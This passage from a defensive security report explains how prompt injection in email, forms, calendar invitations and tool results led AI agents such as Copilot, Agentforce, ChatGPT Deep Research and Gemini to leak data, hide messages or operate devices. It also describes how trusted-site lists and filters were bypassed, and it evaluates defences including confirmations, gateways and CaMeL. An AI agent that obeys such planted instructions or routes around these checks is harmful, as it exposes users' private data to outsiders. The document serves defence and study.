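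Copilot's answer could contain an image, which the program displaying the answer fetched automatically. That request could send company data to whoever ran the website hosting the image, by a route that would not appear on any tool list.

Microsoft had three safeguards against attacks of this kind: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved websites from which images could load. All three failed. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses, so requests could still reach sites that were not on it.

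Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Microsoft also said that no attacker had reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. These options can make Copilot miss a relevant email, but they limit which outsiders can reach the model.

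Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in production. But Willison (2025) wrote at the time that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products. Unlike the version Willison describes, EchoLeak did not require the victim to click a link.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents that work with customer records. An employee could ask an agent to process a lead (a record of a possible customer), and the agent could query other leads while doing so.

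The outsider's text came in through a form on a company's public website, which creates a lead from whatever a visitor types, as with the `last_web_enquiry` field in the invented Harbour Bakery record. The text could stay in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that lead. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma Security, the company that found the flaw, describing this route.

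As with EchoLeak, the data could leave through an image request. A list of trusted websites should have blocked the request, but SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce had let one of its own domains on that list expire. Anyone could have registered it and received the data there.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The score reflects how serious an attack could be, and the published accounts describe a possible theft but don't report an actual one. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began blocking agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

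EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both involved a faulty list of trusted addresses. To keep such a list safe, its owner has to check who controls each address and whether it can forward requests elsewhere.

A narrower query would also have reduced the possible harm. To process one lead, an agent mainly needs that lead's own fields. If the tool had returned only those, the attacker who planted the text could have obtained little more than what they had typed into the form.

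### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Gmail connection

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode searches many sources and writes a report. A user could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web. Radware, the security company that found the flaw, describes in its advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) how an email from an outsider could make the agent send private data from the mailbox to a website.

The harmful operation was an ordinary web request that the agent made from OpenAI's servers, whereas in EchoLeak the program on the user's side fetched an image. A company monitoring its own network would therefore not have seen the request, and would have depended on OpenAI's records to find out whether anyone had used the flaw.

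In Radware's tests, a simple version of the attack worked about half the time, and refinements raised the success rate. Even the lower rate gives the user little protection, because four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

By Radware's account, the flaw arose only when the user combined Gmail with web browsing, so a session that could read Gmail but make no web requests would not have been open to this attack. Radware therefore goes too far when it states that the lack of a click makes such a flaw "impossible to prevent".

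*Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a flaw that could have led to harm. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

### Calendar invitations read by Gemini

An outsider's text can also make an agent take harmful actions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Gemini could read the user's mail, calendar and files, and on some devices it could control home appliances and open other applications.

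The text arrived in emails, calendar invitations or shared documents. It reached the model when the user asked an everyday question, for example about the day's meetings. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, and the harm depended heavily on what Gemini could operate:

| What Gemini could do | Demonstrated harm |
|---|---|
| Answer questions | False or offensive answers |
| Delete calendar events | Lost appointments |
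| Control home devices | Opened windows and a boiler switched on |
| Open a web browser | The user's location or data sent out |
| Open Zoom, a video-call application | Video of the user streamed to others |

The researchers attacked only their own accounts. In its statement on the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded all 14 on video using Google's live products.

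They also rated the risk of each threat they analysed, using a method adapted from car security:

```text
impact     = the worst of four ratings: financial, operational, safety, privacy
likelihood = the average of six scores from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise,
             opportunity, knowledge, preparation time, user interaction
risk       = the entry for that impact and likelihood in a fixed table
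```

Stealing a user's calendar events, for instance, has a "severe" effect on privacy. If such an attack scored 3 on four of the six factors and 2 on the other two, its likelihood would be 16 / 6 = 2.67, or "very likely", and its risk in the table would be "very high".

Under this method, 73% of the threats had a high to critical risk. The figure is a share of the threats the researchers chose to analyse, not of users or attacks. "Likelihood" here mainly measures how easy an attack is, rather than how many people will try it.

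Google added more user confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. The researchers estimate that mitigations would leave a risk between very low and medium. This estimate comes from rescoring the threats, so it is weaker evidence than a new round of attacks would be.

### ReLeak and the return of leaks in Copilot

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026, almost 18 months after EchoLeak became public. Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, found the leaks.

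Copilot could again read work emails, chats and files, and the outsider's text arrived by email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft stated in its documentation that the isolated environment for code blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed.

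Microsoft repaired the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The new leaks do support the narrower point that after one route for sending data out is blocked, the model still reads outsiders' text and can use any other route the product offers.

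In August 2026, TechRadar reported that Microsoft had also fixed CoSnitch, a set of flaws that could make Copilot leak sensitive data (*Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

### How long the repairs took

The dates for the four 2025 cases come from Reddy and Gujral, Nassi and colleagues, and two notices by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team: *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) and *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

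| Case | Reported to the company | Repaired | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| Gemini | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | Up to four months |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About seven weeks |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | Six weeks |

The flaws also existed for some time before anyone reported them. During that time, customers had no fix to install, and most would not have known they needed one. A company that had already limited what its agent could read or do would have had some protection without knowing about the flaw.

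### Asana's mixing of customers' data

The MCP server for Asana, a project management tool, gave AI applications access to a customer's projects, teams and tasks. Even without an attacker or planted text, a bug in Asana's own code could show one company's data to users at another, as UpGuard (2025) reports from Asana's notice to customers.

Many companies share a service like Asana, so the service has to check which company each request comes from and return only that company's data. If the check fails, an ordinary read operation can reveal another company's records, even if the server can't change or send anything. The invented mail server needed a similar check to stop Ben's agent from accessing Carla's draft.

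The bug appears to have been present from the server's release on 1 May 2025 until Asana found it on 4 June. Other users' permissions still limited which records the bug exposed to them.

The bug exposed customers' data, but UpGuard reports no sign that attackers exploited it or that other users viewed the data. However, Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else, so it evidently could not rule out that some had received such data. Users might not have noticed, because a model can include another company's task in a summary without showing where it came from.

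Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. It notified affected customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug. Updates copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) show that the company expected to restore the server on 17 June. Asana also reset every connection, according to SANS's *NewsBites*, so each customer had to decide whether to reconnect.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, someone published a JavaScript package called `postmark-mcp` on NPM. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send messages from their software. Postmark says that it was not involved and that the package impersonated the company.

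Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious code, reports that the package's first versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the package's author a hidden copy of every outgoing email. The harmful operation was sending email, which people had installed the package to do.

Most of the controls around a model would have missed this, because the server added the extra recipient after the host had passed on the call. The model still called the same tool with the same arguments. Whether a user approved each email or a gateway checked the call, only the intended recipient would have been visible. The hidden copy would show up in the email logs, which Koi and Postmark both advise users to check.

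This was a working attack on real users, unlike the researchers' demonstrations, and Postmark states that the package was stealing their email. How much email it stole is very uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated from this that about 300 organisations were together losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

Paubox, a company that sells email services, reports a total of only 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from NPM. Neither figure shows how many victims there were.

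Koi describes a package that developers had recommended to their teams and relied on daily. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which fits poorly with Koi's account. If these dates are right, users had about two days to judge the clean versions. They may have trusted the package more because of Postmark's name than because of its own record.

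The author deleted the package from NPM after Koi asked for an explanation, but this did not remove copies people had already installed. Postmark advised users to uninstall it and to consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email while using it.

### Request forgery in servers that fetch addresses

In server-side request forgery, or request forgery for short, an outsider makes a server fetch an address the outsider chooses. This is dangerous because a server inside a company's network can often open internal pages that the outsider can't reach directly.

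Suppose the invented mail server had a tool called `fetch_attachment` for files that senders store online, and the tool took a web address as its argument. A planted instruction could lead the model to supply the address of an internal page. If the server fetched whatever address it received, it would open that page and return the contents to the model. The builder could prevent this by controlling the destination:

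```text
unsafe:  fetch any address given in the call
safer:   take a file identifier and build the address from one fixed host,
         then check the destination again before following a redirect
```

The second check matters because a website can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the program to fetch a different address. Without that check, a request could start at a permitted host and end at an internal one.

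The general-purpose web tool in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases checked the values it received but not where redirects led, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An attacker, or a model manipulated by text, could use the path argument to send a request to an internal or outside address. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google gave it a severity score of 8.0.

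Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google added lists of permitted and blocked address ranges. It also added protection against DNS rebinding, in which a website's name starts to point to a different machine after the server has checked it.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the Google flaw and similar flaws in servers from four other organisations. JPMorgan Chase's documentation server had two tools for fetching content. One checked the website against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's address, so the adaptation introduced the weakness. The bank confirmed the finding and deployed a fix.

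Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, fixed a request forgery flaw by restricting its setting for the address of Google's services to Google's own hosts. The French government's digital directorate, DINUM, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang also fixed request forgery flaws in their servers. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform had fetched addresses supplied by other parties.

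A researcher reported these flaws, and the NVD entry describes what an attacker could do, not an actual theft. Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. That five such organisations made it is good evidence that the mistake is easy to make. Working out how common it is would also require the number of servers Mohiuddin examined without finding the flaw.

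The builder of a single server can fix request forgery, but needs to check every tool that takes an address or part of one for it, including tools labeled read-only.

### Whether fewer operations would have helped

Blocking an agent from reading incoming mail would prevent emails from misleading it, but would also prevent it from summarising the inbox. The table therefore covers only operations or data that each product could have done without while still serving its main purpose. The answers are inferences from the published causes, not results of tests.

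Removing the ability to send email would have made no difference to EchoLeak, because Copilot could not send email. Restricting how much the agent could read would have limited the harm in more of these cases, regardless of how the data left.

| Case | What the builder could have left out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Access to files the user's question did not need | Limited it: the image request would have carried less data |
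| ForcedLeak | Queries about other customers while processing one lead | Limited it: the agent would have had little to reveal |
| ShadowLeak | Web requests in a session with access to Gmail | Prevented it |
| Gemini invitations | Deleting events, controlling home devices and opening other applications | Limited it: false answers would still have been possible |
| ReLeak | Running code and saving files | Limited it: the leak through images would have remained |
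| Asana | Access to some kinds of record | Limited it: the remaining read operations could still have mixed up customers |
| postmark-mcp | Nothing, since users installed it to send email | Made no difference: the author controlled the server's code |
| Request forgery at Google | The general web tool, where users needed only database tools | Prevented it for those users |
| Request forgery at JPMorgan | The fetching tool that accepted any address | Prevented it, if the tool with the list of permitted domains was enough |
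| Request forgery at Weaviate | Nothing, since the fault was in an address setting | Made no difference: the setting needed a restriction |

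## Controls on tool calls and how well they work

An agent often needs an operation that could do harm. For example, a mail agent that answers customers has to read messages from strangers and may have to send the replies. Builders and administrators can still limit what each call does, and model developers can try to make the model harder to mislead.

### Removing tools and saving drafts

Proton Bridge MCP is a server for people who use the encrypted mail service Proton. Its author explains where each of its protections stops, which makes it a useful example. The user chooses one of three modes, according to Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026):

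| Mode | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| `readonly` | Read mail, but change no mail or files |
| `organise` | Also file, label, tag and draft |
| `full` | Also send |

In `organise` mode, the model never receives the sending tools. The stated reason for withholding them, rather than offering them and refusing the calls, is that a refusal appears in the conversation, where an attacker can use planted text to argue against it. This reason applies only to refusals the model can override. If the server rejects a call regardless of what the model writes, an attacker can't get the call through by persuading the model.

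A planted instruction can't make an agent call a tool it doesn't have, but it may still cause harm through the tools that remain. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test in which a user asks an agent for urgent emails. In a successful attack, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. An agent that can only file and label mail could hide a message in much the same way.

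The effect of leaving out a tool is easy to predict, because every task that needs it fails or goes back to the user. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server. The others may need to make changes, or may not know the mode exists.

Limiting an agent to saving drafts is less restrictive than removing email altogether, since the agent can still write messages. Proton Bridge MCP's sending tools accept a `draft=true` setting that saves the message for the user to send. In `full` mode, the model chooses this setting, so a manipulated model could send the message itself. Saving drafts protects the user from this only if the sending tools are unavailable.

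Even a clear mode needs checking against the tool list. Considus says its `organise` mode leaves out five tools that send mail, but the product's security page, *How Proton Bridge MCP treats your mail*, lists six such tools. These include `unsubscribe`, which can send an email to leave a mailing list.

### Limits on recipients and destinations

An agent that has to send mail may not need to send it to everyone. The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted addresses or domains. A company whose agent only writes to colleagues could use this rule:

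```text
permit  send_message  if every recipient, including copies, is at ourcompany.example
refuse  send_message  otherwise
```

The rule stops the agent from emailing a stranger even if the model follows a planted instruction. It doesn't stop false or embarrassing messages to colleagues, and it prevents the agent from answering a new customer.

Proton Bridge MCP uses a more flexible rule based on where the server first found an address. Anyone named in the From, To, Cc or Reply-To line of a message counts as a correspondent. If an address appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment, the server refuses to send to it, and no argument in the call can override this.

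| Where the address appeared | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|
| In the address lines of a message | Yes |
| Only in text or an attachment that the model read in this session | No, unless the user adds it to a list of exceptions |
| In nothing that the model read in this session | Yes, because the rule has nothing to compare it with |

The second row covers the simplest kind of theft, in which an email contains instructions for the agent to forward private data to an address in the same email. The user keeps the list of exceptions in the server's settings, where the model can't edit it.

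Considus says the rule restricts this route but doesn't close it. Outsiders write the address lines of their own messages, so they can make themselves correspondents. The rule also doesn't check message contents, so it can't prevent the agent from putting private data in a reply to a real correspondent.

The protection creates extra work for the user when an address in the text is genuine. If a supplier writes "please send invoices to our accounts department" and gives an address, the agent can't use it until the user edits the settings. Considus gives no figures for how often this happens.

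A separate list controls which addresses the model can send mail from. By default, it contains the user's own addresses, so a manipulated model can't send mail as someone else.

Email rules don't cover web requests. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends sending an MCP system's outgoing connections through a filter that permits only particular web addresses and access methods. The filter acts on connections rather than tool calls, so it can also stop a faulty or malicious server from contacting an address that no tool call mentions. The list of permitted addresses needs upkeep, as the leaks through approved websites in Copilot and Agentforce showed.

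### Tool annotations

Tool annotations help a host decide which calls need more care. MCP has four yes-or-no hints, and a host should assume the cautious answer if the server gives none:

| Hint | What it describes | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | Yes |
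| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems | Yes |

With a trusted server, the host might run a read-only tool without asking the user and show a warning before a destructive one. But even labels set in good faith can mislead. A builder could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false for a tool that sends email, because sending adds a message and destroys nothing, yet nobody can take the email back. The host would have to use `openWorldHint` to detect that the tool contacts outsiders.

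A server can label a tool read-only even if calling it deletes files. Under MCP, clients should therefore treat annotations like this one as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. According to Model Context Protocol, the project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

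A host could use tool annotations without relying on them completely. For example, it could check them against other information about the server, and block tools that contact outside systems once the session has read private data. But Model Context Protocol found in March 2026 that no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval requests. Most clients trusted a server because the user had chosen to install it.

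Annotations cause users little inconvenience unless they are missing. In the registry sample described earlier, 58.8% of tools had none. A host that followed the cautious defaults would treat those tools as potentially destructive and might ask the user to approve harmless searches.

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March. One, written by GitHub and OpenAI staff, would add trust and sensitivity labels that could help a host detect the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and an outbound operation. However, the server would still supply the labels, and they would not make the model ignore a planted instruction.

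### User confirmation

Confirmation puts a person between the model's request and its effect. How much protection it gives depends partly on who supplies the answer.

In Proton Bridge MCP, 13 tools run only if the call contains `confirmed=true`. Six of these tools send mail, three delete drafts or labels, and four make changes that are tedious to undo, such as moving many messages at once. The model should add this argument only after showing the user what the call will do. Considus calls this "a speed bump rather than a wall", because a manipulated model could add the argument without asking.

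MCP's `input_required` reply avoids this weakness if the host passes the server's question to the user instead of answering automatically. The user's answer goes back through the host, so the model doesn't have to take part. Supabase, a database company, wants to ask such questions before creating a paid project or running a query that would delete data, according to Model Context Protocol.

There is little evidence on how carefully people read these requests. Dziemian and colleagues argue that records of an agent's tool calls are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, but they did not test this on users. Their competition shows why users shouldn't rely on the agent's final answer. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the judges also examined that answer and failed any attack it revealed. Participants still produced thousands of successful attacks.

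An approval request before the call gives the user a better chance of catching a mistake, provided it shows the real recipient and the full text. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day, spending ten seconds on each request takes ten minutes. Spending two seconds on each takes only two minutes, but the user could easily miss a wrong address.

Users may take approval requests more seriously if they see fewer of them. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, described earlier, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a host asked only about those, the user would see roughly one request for every 125 calls. But the host would have to identify the irreversible calls, and it can't rely on an untrusted server's annotations to do so.

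Developers who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on isolated environments, according to Model Context Protocol. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise in several of the designs it surveys, where the system asks a person only when an action breaks one of its rules.

Approving a server once gives weaker control than approving each of its calls. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without another approval request.

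### Gateways

A gateway lets an administrator apply the same rules to every user, including those whose hosts never ask for confirmation. But SC Media reports that Akamai, an internet company, has warned that a mismatch between a request's header and body could let the request bypass security controls.

MCP leaves it to the server to reject a request whose header and body name different tools. An administrator who doesn't control the server can have the gateway make the comparison:

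```text
if the tool name in the header differs from the one in the body:  refuse
if the tool name is not on the permitted list:                    refuse
otherwise:                                                        pass on the call
```

The client writes the tool name in both the header and the body from the same function call, so a manipulated model can't normally make the two differ. Checking that they match matters most when people connect clients that the administrator hasn't reviewed. Reading the body takes more work than reading a header, but it also lets the gateway apply rules to recipients and other arguments.

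A gateway that checks only tool names allows every use of a permitted tool. It also can't detect what a server does after receiving the call, such as sending hidden copies, as `postmark-mcp` did. The NSA considers MCP-aware security proxies, which inspect messages between components, a partial and immature defence. It published this advice in May 2026, two months before the new headers were introduced.

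Researchers have tested a more detailed form of filtering called Progent, which checks each tool call against rules on which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. An ordinary program makes the decision, so the agent's model can't override it, but a language model writes the rules and could make them too broad. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested the defence Progent with the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the tool results. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average share of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers wrote with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6% of cases, so knowing about the defence gave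 the attacker no advantage in this test.

The result is encouraging but narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. They used one weak model and one handwritten attack template, and did not test a stronger attack that adjusts its text automatically. The Progent paper had reported a fall from 39.9% to 1.0% on the same benchmark with a different setup.

Gateways are also a convenient place to log tool calls. A log can't stop a leak, but without one an organisation may never learn what an agent sent. NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. Proton Bridge MCP keeps its own, smaller log, which records recipients, subjects and refused calls, but only the length of each message, so that the log doesn't become a second copy of the mailbox.

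### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes. One model plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose a user writes, "Find the start time in Anna's last email and send it to Ben." In simplified form, the planning model might write this program:

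```python
message = search_messages(sender="Anna", limit=1)
time = ask_reader("When does the meeting start?", message, type=Time)
send_message(to="ben@ourcompany.example", text=f"The meeting starts at {time}.")
```

CaMeL then handles the task as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Ben's address comes from the user's contacts, which the system treats as trusted here.
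2. An interpreter, the program that runs the code, fetches Anna's email and stores it. The planning model never sees the text.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns a time. It can't call a tool or add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter records that the time came from the email. It also tracks who may read each value.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its rules. One might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, and another might forbid sending private data to anyone who may not read it.

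An instruction planted in Anna's email could make the model that reads it return the wrong time, and Ben might miss the meeting. The instruction couldn't add a second recipient or a search for other messages, because the program already fixes the possible actions.

If the user instead asked the agent to send the time to "the address Anna gives", the recipient would come from untrusted text, so the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the user, depending on its rules. A request such as "do whatever Anna asks" fits the design even less well, because the planning model can't choose the right steps without knowing what she wrote.

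According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. The defence used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers also showed that information can leak through the values the program passes on and, indirectly, through which steps it takes.

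#### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks its rules while the program runs, so it may detect a forbidden step only after many others have finished. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. The system converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker (formal verification software) examines every path through them.

In their example, an agent reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's address from the messages and sends Bob a direct message. This rule applies:

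```text
AG(call_send_direct_message -> recipient_trusted)
```

`A` means "on every path" and `G` means "at every point", so the rule requires every direct message to go to a trusted recipient. The address came from the chat, where anyone in the channel could have written it. The checker finds the path that breaks the rule and returns that path to the planning model, which can write a different plan.

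CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules, but not how often that would help.

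Advance checking covered 22 of the 28 CaMeL rules the researchers tried to reproduce. The other six depended on facts the system learns only while running, such as who can open a shared file.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
| Both allowed a plan that failed to do the task | 22 |
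| Both blocked the task | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |

Each system completed only about half the tasks. Some tasks failed because the small model produced poor plans, but the security rules also blocked 17 harmless tasks under both systems. The researchers had turned off the repair of rejected plans, so CaMeLoT might complete more tasks in normal use.

#### Several agents at once

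Dividing a task among agents weakens CaMeL even if every agent uses it. One agent may pass on text it got from an outsider, and the next may treat that text as its user's instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is protected.

Their version, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses to put anything that came from a tool into the instruction channel. The researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model with each design:

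| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a very large difference for the older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps that model. The researchers warn against treating this result as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapt to a model may succeed where a fixed set of attacks fails.

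On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, which has 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. As in code mode, the agents also needed descriptions of what every tool returns.

These tests used only the fixed plan, without rules about where data may go. Adding such rules could block more leaks but also more legitimate tasks. A company with a strong model would have to decide whether protection from new attacks is worth losing roughly one task in seven.

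### Training models and screening text

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. This protection disrupts users the least, since the agent keeps all its tools and asks no extra questions. But it works only some of the time, and its success depends heavily on the type of agent and how many times an attacker tries.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give several figures. Narisetty and colleagues quote those for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat those for Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5:

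| Model | Type of agent | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 100 | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, constrained | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
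| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests changed between cards. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also appear to be shares of all attempts, whereas the earlier rows for 10 or more attempts give the chance that at least one succeeded. Results also vary widely with the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 tries.

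Newer models have done better on at least one outside test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in content rather than from the user. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

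Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reads the same system card less favourably, concluding that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking prompt injection. A model can improve on one test and get worse on another, so a single best result is weak evidence of how well a mail agent will resist prompt injection.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a low failure rate when the attacker's instruction came directly through chat, but higher rates when it came through tools and outside content. An agent that reads a mailbox faces the second kind of attack.

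#### Results from a public competition

People outside the AI companies have tested many models under the same rules. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

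The participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat the results as an upper limit on vulnerability to a single message, not an estimate of real attacks. But the count includes every failed experiment, which lowers the rate.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its partners include the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre for AI standards, and developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. New rounds matter because developers can train models against old attacks, which makes a fixed test less informative over time.

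#### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can send more than one message. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

```text
chance of at least one success = 1 - (1 - p)^n

p = chance that one attempt succeeds
n = number of attempts
```

For Opus 4.5, the measured results rose more slowly than this formula predicts:

| Attempts | Measured | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt |
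|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at those tasks keep failing. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from many attempts on one target. Even so, the measured chance of a successful attack was more than 13 times higher after 100 attempts than after one.

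An attacker can also try many targets once each. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and the attacker's email reaches the agents of 1,000 employees. On average, five of those agents would follow the instruction, even if the attempts aren't independent. How serious the harm is depends on what those agents can read and whom they can contact.

#### Filters for planted instructions

Some systems screen text before the model reads it or check the model's output afterwards. These filters need no change to the agent's tools, but an attacker can adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including filters and specially trained models, using attacks designed for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of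 them.

Google's screening service, Model Armor, was one of the defences that failed this often. It may still stop ordinary attacks, and developers have reason to use it as an additional layer. But an administrator shouldn't permit a combination of tools that would be dangerous without a filter.

### What official guidance recommends

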